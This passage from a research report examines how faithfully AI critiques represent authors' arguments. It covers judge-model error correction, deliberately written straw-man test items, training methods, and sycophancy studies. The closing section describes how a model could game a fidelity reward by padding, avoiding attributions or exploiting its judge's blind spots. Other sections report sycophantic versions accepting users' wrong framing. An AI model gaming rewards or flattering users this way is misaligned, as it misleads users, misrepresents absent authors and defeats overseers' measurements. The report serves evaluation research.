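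Human annotators failed this reply on all four of the competition's criteria (the amount, quality, relevance and clarity of information) because GPT-4.1 had argued for the user's side. Six judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-4.1, passed the reply on all four.

Six judges provide less evidence than six independent opinions if they make the same mistakes. Across the competition, the two Claude judges' scores had a correlation of 0.84, and the two GPT judges' scores had a correlation of 0.77. The judges agreed much less with people. A baseline that passed every reply had an overall F1 of 0.67, higher than any of the six models, which scored between 0.51 and 0.64.

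All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might well notice that a reply supports the wrong side. The reply also didn't misreport anyone, so the example isn't direct evidence about attributions. It is more relevant to checking whether a critique answers the main argument, because that also requires a judge to notice when a fluent reply on the right subject doesn't address the argument. The models on a judging panel should come from different companies, and people should check a sample of the panel's verdicts, including unanimous ones.

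### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If people grade a sample of the same attributions, the researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and adjust the result. Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful attributions that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of faithful ones that it accepts. The share that the judge flags overall, called the apparent rate, mixes correct flags with false alarms:

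apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for judge models, with a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation. Kim and colleagues used it to correct their estimates of how often two reviewers raise the same point.

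Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20% of attributions as unfaithful. The corrected rate is

(0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.75 = 13.3%

In a set of 1,000 attributions, about 133 would be unfaithful, and the judge would flag 113 of them. It would also flag 87 of the 867 faithful ones, so more than 40% of its flags would be false alarms.

Errors in the estimates of the judge's accuracy carry over into the corrected rate. If people had graded 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful attributions to measure that accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from roughly 6% to 21%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, the share of faithful attributions that the judge marks as unfaithful. When most attributions are faithful, a small change in this rate has a large effect on the result, so the graded sample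 should include plenty of faithful ones.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction fails. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so a small J magnifies errors in the other numbers. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In the example, it is 0.75. For GPT-5.2 judging whole reviews in *HalluPeer*, the published figures imply a J of about 0.16, so a one-point error in the apparent rate would become an error of about six points in the corrected rate. For single sentences, J was about 0.57.

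When two groups are compared, a judge may grade one more accurately than the other, so measuring its accuracy once and using the result for both can be misleading. In one of Fiedler's tests, a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, and its J was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. Using the same accuracy estimates for both models could have produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

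The same could happen when comparing hostile and neutral requests. Suppose 10% of attributions are unfaithful after neutral requests and 20% after hostile ones. The judge catches 85% of the unfaithful attributions in neutral critiques but only 40% in hostile ones, perhaps because the hostile distortions are subtler, and it wrongly flags 10% of the faithful attributions in both. It would then flag 17.5% of all neutral attributions and 16% of all hostile ones. Correcting both rates using the judge's accuracy on neutral critiques gives estimates of 10% and 8%, so hostility would seem to make the model more faithful.

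People therefore need to grade a separate sample for each kind of request. Researchers could also use these samples with PPI++, which was more reliable than the Rogan–Gladen correction in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was poor. PPI++ starts with the error rate that people found in their sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the rates based on the judge's grades for the full set and for the sample. When the judge is poor, that fraction is small, so the estimate stays close to the rate people found.

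### Writing straw men on purpose

To measure a judge's sensitivity, researchers need a good supply of unfaithful attributions, which may be rare in ordinary critiques. They could write some deliberately. These are examples for the parking essay:

| Test item | Correct grade | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| "This hopeless plan does at least exempt disabled drivers." | Faithful | Whether a harsh tone counts against an accurate statement |
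| "This thoughtful essay proves that parking charges improve roads." | Unfaithful | Whether a friendly tone hides an exaggeration |
| "The essayist admits that the whole plan 'may be wrong'." | Unfaithful | Whether the judge reads exact words in context |
| "The essayist would end the charge only if shops closed." | Unfaithful | Whether the judge notices a changed condition |
| "The case for the charge rests on a cousin's town." | Unfaithful | Whether the judge notices a weak man |

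Each unfaithful item should be paired with a faithful version that differs as little as possible, such as "The essayist would end the charge if it reduced sales in the affected shops." Otherwise a judge could score well by learning that straw men tend to be short or rude. The faithful versions would also make it possible to measure the judge's specificity, which is the share of faithful items it correctly accepts.

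Existing work has come close to pairing realistic straw men with the texts they distort. In their 2026 reconstruction study, Ryu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 insert named fallacies, including straw men, into arguments. The model did better when first given a breakdown of the argument's premises, because it could then put the fallacy in the central reasoning instead of in an aside. But these straw men come without the text they distort, so a judge can't check them against an original. *HalluPeer* supplies the original paper, but most of its planted errors are small edits to single sentences, while a real straw man may build up over a paragraph.

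Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. If so, researchers would overestimate the judge's sensitivity, and the corrected error rate would be too low. Errors written by one model could have a recognizable style. That doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in *HalluPeer*, where the trained judges did almost as well on errors written by two other models. Still, it would be safer to have people write some of the items, and to add real misreadings as testers find them.

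### What authors can and can't settle

Authors are well placed to spot misreadings of their work, but they aren't neutral. A score based on their approval would reward models for flattering them. Rapoport's first rule, which asks critics to restate a position so well that its author thanks them, has the same problem.

The ReviewScore study offers some evidence on how useful authors' testimony is. Ryu and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' replies to their reviewers and asked it again which criticisms were misinformed. Its overall F1 rose from 0.448 to 0.498. The gain came from criticisms that gave reasons, for which F1 rose from 0.403 to 0.493. F1 barely changed for questions, and it fell from 0.222 to 0.125 for criticisms without reasons, though another measure of agreement improved. The researchers suggest that the authors' bias influenced the model in those cases. Even the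 overall gain is hard to interpret because the human annotators could read the same replies when they set the correct answers, so the replies may have increased agreement partly by persuading both the model and the annotators.

Authors may also remember what they meant better than what they wrote. The parking essayist may have had a large fall in sales in mind, but the essay doesn't say so. A critic who reports the condition as written is faithful to the text. The essayist's explanation is a reason to revise the essay, not to lower the critic's score.

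Asking the author a narrower question than "Is this fair?" would reduce these problems. The author could see only the list of attributions, without the objections or the user's request, and mark any that misreport the text. For each one, the author would have to point to the passage that shows the mistake, and someone else would decide whether it does. If the author complains that the critique left something out, they would have to point to the missing passage and explain which attribution it changes. Evaluators could report separately how often authors accepted the account, so that an author's vanity or gratitude doesn't change the fidelity score.

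## How fidelity could be trained

Developers could use a fidelity score to train models as well as test them. Nobody seems to have done this for rebuttals of essays, but researchers have trained models to quote documents exactly, to restate arguments and to give feedback that authors accept. Developers have also published how they want models to treat views they are asked to oppose.

### What developers say they want

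Anthropic wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test. It tries to make Claude even-handed partly through character training, in which reinforcement learning rewards replies that better match a list of written traits. Anthropic has published seven examples of traits related to politics, including discussing political topics "as objectively and fairly as possible" and answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. None of them is about accurately reporting what a particular text says. A model could have all seven and still wrongly tell a user that the parking essayist ignores disabled drivers.

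Anthropic also wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones. That makes sense for Claude's own statements, but a critique that replaces an author's loaded word with a neutral one makes the author's position sound milder than it does in the text.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks models to present "the strongest arguments for each position" on disputed topics, and to write one-sided pieces on request, such as a case for limiting buildings to three stories. Two other rules are more relevant to fidelity. The factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and what an essay says is mostly a factual matter. By default, models should also not mislead third parties by lying or deliberately withholding important information.

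A user can override the rule against misleading people only with an explicit instruction. "Tear this apart" presumably isn't one, so a model following the Spec could rebut the parking essay as harshly as the user likes but shouldn't hide the one-year trial. In a post about the Spec, OpenAI says a user's request to be roasted should generally outrank the default policy against abuse. Unlike that user, the author of a pasted op-ed hasn't agreed to the treatment. None of the Spec's examples of one-sided writing includes a text by somebody else. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which might help when a user describes an essay wrongly.

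These documents describe intentions, and there is much less evidence about their effects. Anthropic's high scores for even-handedness don't show what character training contributed, because its post includes no comparison with the same model trained without the traits. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts derived from the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used judge models to score the replies. GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but its scores for avoiding political manipulation were lower. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but that is easier than representing one author accurately.

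### Training models to quote

At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained a model called GopherCite to back each answer to a question with an exact quotation from a web page or a document the user supplied. The training had five steps:

1. An existing model, Gopher, wrote tens of thousands of answers with quotations, and human raters picked out the good ones. This produced about 5,000 examples.
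2. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher on those examples. After only 60 training steps, its quotations were perfect about 75% of the time.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers and marked whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. A reward model learned to predict their judgments.
4. Reinforcement learning trained GopherCite to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.
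5. Raters judged the new model's answers, and the cycle started again.

The software could also force quotations to be exact. Once the model began to quote, it could only produce words that matched a passage in the source.

Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions that called for an explanation. When the system skipped the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

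Forced quotation prevents invented quotations but not selective ones. GopherCite's raters judged each quotation by its words and the document's title, so one taken out of context could pass. Menick and colleagues found that the model sometimes chose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. The reward is also wrong for critique because it favors quotations that support the model's own claim. A model trained this way to write rebuttals could learn to pick phrases like "customers will stay away", which support its objection only when the next sentence is left out.

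Quotation is a small part of the research on supporting text with evidence. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviewed 134 papers, of which 13% dealt with quoting and 75% with citing. Prompting was used in 78% of the papers and training in 45%, and training usually meant imitating examples rather than reinforcement learning. Rebuttal was not among the six most common tasks, which included question answering, summarization and fact verification.

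*Verifiable by Design* (2024) uses DPO to make a model quote more from its training data. That might help with famous books, which Banting's chatbots misquoted from memory, but it matters less when the user has pasted in the essay.

### Learning from authors' replies

Users who rate a critique may not know the text it criticizes, but the text's author does. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) used authors' replies to their reviewers to train a model to give feedback on scientific papers.

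Researchers collected the public reviews of about 19,000 papers submitted to the ICLR conference. GPT-4.1 split the reviews into comments and matched each with the authors' reply. A comment counted as successful if the authors agreed with it and said they would act on it, by revising the paper or in future work. The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on successful comments, then trained it further with DPO on two kinds of pairs. In one kind, the preferred set of comments included more that authors had accepted. In the other, the rejected version was a successful comment that GPT-5 mini had deliberately made generic, vague, inaccurate, inessential or unsupportive.

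Training on the inaccurate versions of comments comes closest to training for fidelity. GPT-5 mini made these versions by adding "plausible but factually wrong claims about the paper's content, methods, or results", so the model being trained learned to prefer a comment with accurate attributions to the same comment with a false one. Developers could make similar pairs of rebuttals to essays. For example, the preferred rebuttal might say that the essayist would end the charge if it reduced sales, and the rejected one that the essayist would keep it regardless.

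A separate model, trained to predict how authors would respond, estimated that 8.0% of the original Qwen model's comments would succeed. The estimate rose to 9.2% after fine-tuning and 14.7% after DPO, but GPT-5.2 reached 45.8% without any of this training. Thirteen authors also judged feedback on their own papers and considered 58.1% of the trained model's comments valid, compared with 41.5% for the original Qwen model and 72.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. With only about 60 comments from each model, the improvement from training was not statistically significant.

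It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from reporting papers more accurately, because comments can be invalid for other reasons and the main results don't separate the effect of the inaccurate versions from that of the other four. Misreadings still occurred. Authors responded to invalid comments by pointing to something already in the paper at rates of 4.6% to 24.2% for the three models and 1.3% for human reviewers.

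The labels are also biased, because authors replying to reviewers want their papers accepted and so have a reason to agree politely with someone who has misread them. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that such incentives shape the replies. Two of the researchers also labeled a sample by hand and agreed on 87% of the validity labels, but nearly all the labels were the same, so their agreement was no better than chance (a kappa of 0). This result gives little evidence of how reliably the labels identify the comments that authors rejected, which are the most likely to contain misreadings.

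### Learning to restate arguments

A critic who can list an author's premises correctly should be less likely to attack the wrong ones. In their 2026 study, Ryu and colleagues built software that restates arguments and then trained models on its output. The software works in stages:

1. A model looks for fallacies, so that the restatement can preserve them.
2. It writes the argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, including premises the author left unstated.
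3. It translates the list into formal logic, and a program checks whether the premises imply the conclusion. Arguments with a formally invalid structure skip this check.
4. The program deletes premises that no proof of the conclusion needs, and the model translates the rest back into English.
5. A judge model checks that the restatement is accurate and complete and has no unnecessary premises.

If a check fails, the first model gets feedback and tries again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran this process on 3,175 arguments averaging 269 words. The arguments came from debate handbooks, websites, a *New York Times* opinion column and other language models.

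The researchers fine-tuned small models to produce these restatements, then trained them on seven other tasks, such as rating the quality of an argument or deciding whether a legal argument is correct. On the legal task, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.9 with the restatement training and 54.7 without it. It also improved on the other six tasks, but by less than one point on four of them. Gains were smaller when the restatements had not gone through the judge's feedback, which suggests that their accuracy mattered.

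None of the seven tasks involved writing a critique, and a developer who used the data to train a model for that could run into two problems. The restatements don't mark the roughly 41% of premises that the original arguments left unstated, so a model trained on the restatements might write "the essayist claims" about something the essayist only assumes. The researchers also left fallacious arguments out of the training data because including them lowered scores on the other tasks. A model that criticizes essays needs practice with fallacious arguments so that it learns to report bad reasoning without improving it.

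Ryu and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a next step, since an argument can have several faithful restatements and imitation teaches only one. They didn't try it because they lacked a judge that was reliable enough.

### Prompting and checking

Users and companies can also change how a model writes a critique without retraining it. The simplest method is to ask the model to state the author's position before criticizing that position. This is mainly advice, in the spirit of Rapoport's first rule. Its most obvious benefit is that the user can compare the statement with the text before reading any objections. The closest experiment, in which the FaithConflict models reasoned about a document's claim before summarizing it, had mixed results.

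A stricter version would hide the user's opinion during the first step, giving the model only the essay and asking it to list the essay's claims, conditions and concessions. The model would then receive the user's request and write the critique from the essay and the list. The user's opinion couldn't influence the list, although the model might still ignore the list when writing the critique. This is a proposal, but a similar separation worked for tone in experiments by Isley and colleagues, where Claude Sonnet 5's judgment was steadier when it wrote its reply first and softened it afterwards.

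Forced quotation has more evidence behind it. GopherCite showed that software can guarantee that quotations are exact, and Schreieder and colleagues describe "chain-of-quote" prompting, which ties each step of a model's reasoning to quoted evidence. But the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study had to quote the paper for every criticism, and they still said content was missing when it was there. For such complaints, a better rule might be to make the model quote the passage closest to what it says is missing. Before writing that the parking essay ignores disabled drivers, it would have to look for that passage, and would probably find "Disabled drivers should pay nothing." Like the two-step method, this is only a proposal.

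A second model could check the draft against the text and send back any false attributions. The nearest tests come from other tasks. The judge in Ryu and colleagues' software does this for restated arguments, and the resulting data was more useful for training. The AAAI conference's reviewing system checked its own drafts, but misreadings remained a common complaint, so the check missed some. Checkers also raise false alarms. In *HalluPeer*, GPT-5.2 flagged about 16% of unaltered sentences. At that rate, it would flag one or two of every ten accurate attributions in a critique, and the model might then change something that was right.

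### Why user ratings are a weak reward

User ratings are easy to collect, but they are a poor reward for fidelity. The author isn't there to object to a false attribution, and a user who dislikes the essay may enjoy a one-sided account of it even if they notice the error.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared what users like with how accurate a model is. They created four versions of an assistant by varying the standing instructions given to GPT-5.4 mini. The baseline had no added instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Naveed and Fain tested all four on factual questions where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, and on social situations where the user's assumptions might need questioning.

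| Version | Accuracy after pushback | Accepted the user's framing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 50.5% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% |

All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge without pushback, so the instructions hadn't made any of them less knowledgeable.

Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. Its average rating for respect was 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. The baseline's ratings did not differ significantly from those of either sycophantic version. A developer who relied on these ratings would reject the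 most accurate version and have no clear reason to prefer the baseline to the version that was right 8.7% of the time.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of opinion. Participants never chose between a true reply and a false one, so the results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions also changed warmth and agreement together, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner rather than its disagreement. If so, a kinder version might be just as accurate and get better ratings. In a second study, 198 people used the assistants for feedback on their own emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. Neither study involved a text by someone absent. The pull toward a one-sided account could be stronger in that case, since the user has less to lose from an error.

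An instruction to be objective also didn't stop the model from following the user's opinion of a text. When users said they disliked a piece of work, the feedback from the version told to be objective became less positive in about 93% of the comparisons that weren't ties. As in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, this measures only tone.

A sensible approach would be to have users rate whether the objections are useful and have a judge with access to the text grade the attributions.

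### How a model could game a fidelity reward

A reward for fidelity would create bad incentives of its own. If developers rewarded a model for the share of its attributions that are faithful, the hostile rebuttal of the parking essay would earn 0.58. The model could raise that score without treating the essayist any better.

The easiest way to game a fidelity reward is to pad the rebuttal with a long neutral summary. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) studies this problem in question answering, where the reward is the share of sentences that the sources support. A model can earn it by copying sentences or by writing vacuous ones, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The paper counts a sentence as vacuous if the question alone supports it, and its training method gives credit for sentences the model wrote itself. A judge of critiques could similarly give no credit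 for "The essay discusses parking" if the user's request already says so. Developers could also penalize length. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) rewarded short extracts, though for the sake of speed. Both measures are still proposals for critiques.

Counting errors instead of taking a percentage would also make padding pointless, but it would encourage the model to avoid attributions. A rebuttal consisting only of "Parking charges ruin shops" contains no false statement about the essayist, but it doesn't engage with the essay. Researchers have faced a similar problem with factual answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes an earlier reward that adds terms for detail and relevance so that models don't just write very short answers.

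*Veri-R1* (2025), which trains models to check claims, offers another remedy. The model gets full credit for a verdict only if it has found all the key evidence. A separate reward equals the number of items that appear in both the model's evidence and the correct set, divided by the number that appear in either. To adapt this, several readers could list what an objection must take into account. For the objection that the charge could ruin the shops, the list would contain the one-year trial and the promise to end a harmful charge. A critique that mentioned only the trial and the cousin's town would score 1/3, because one of the three items is in both sets. Researchers have used both rewards in training, but for other tasks, so using them for critiques is also still a proposal.

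A lenient judge would give the model credit for repairing the author's argument. The model might write that the essayist "presents evidence that parking revenue improves roads", when the essay only mentions a cousin's town. Developers could use the stricter of the two rubrics for weak arguments, and could also build preference pairs in which the preferred critique reports the author's mistake and the rejected one fixes it without mentioning it. Some support for this comes from summarizing, where preference pairs that favored faithful summaries halved one small model's FaithConflict gap. Looking for fallacies first may also help. Ryu and colleagues added that step because their older software, which lacked it, failed to faithfully restate 81.6% of arguments with informal fallacies.

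Finally, the model could become reluctant to object. An accurate summary with no criticism would earn a perfect fidelity score, but it isn't what the user asked for. Adding a score for the quality of the objections helps only partly, as this invented example shows:

| Reply | Fidelity | Quality of objections | Sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile straw man | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.53 | 0 |
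| Fair critique | 0.92 | 0.60 | 1.52 | 0.60 |
| Summary without objections | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The straw man scores slightly higher than the fair critique when the rewards are summed. The gated reward counts only the objections, and only if fidelity is at least 0.90, so the straw man and the bare summary both score zero. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses a similar gate for medical questions, where a model could otherwise guess the answer and attach a superficial citation. Nobody seems to have tried it on critiques.

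A gate can also stop a model from learning. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favors those that score above the group's average. If every rebuttal in the group fails the gate, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *MedAgent-R1* first fine-tunes the model on examples that are both correct and faithful, which should make such groups less common.

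Mun and colleagues' results show why developers should watch for reluctance. The original Qwen model made about 21 comments per paper, and the trained versions made 4 to 6. Human reviewers made 5 to 6, so the trained models may have learned to be selective, but the researchers note that the models could also be covering less.

A model trained with any of these rewards may learn which errors its judge misses. If the judge rarely detects when a critique drops the word "some" from an author's claim, training could make that omission more common while scores rise. *Copying Is Not Grounding* guards against this by measuring errors with a judge from a different model family that wasn't used in training. For critiques, people should also grade a fresh sample after each round of training, because the remaining errors will increasingly be ones the training judge misses.
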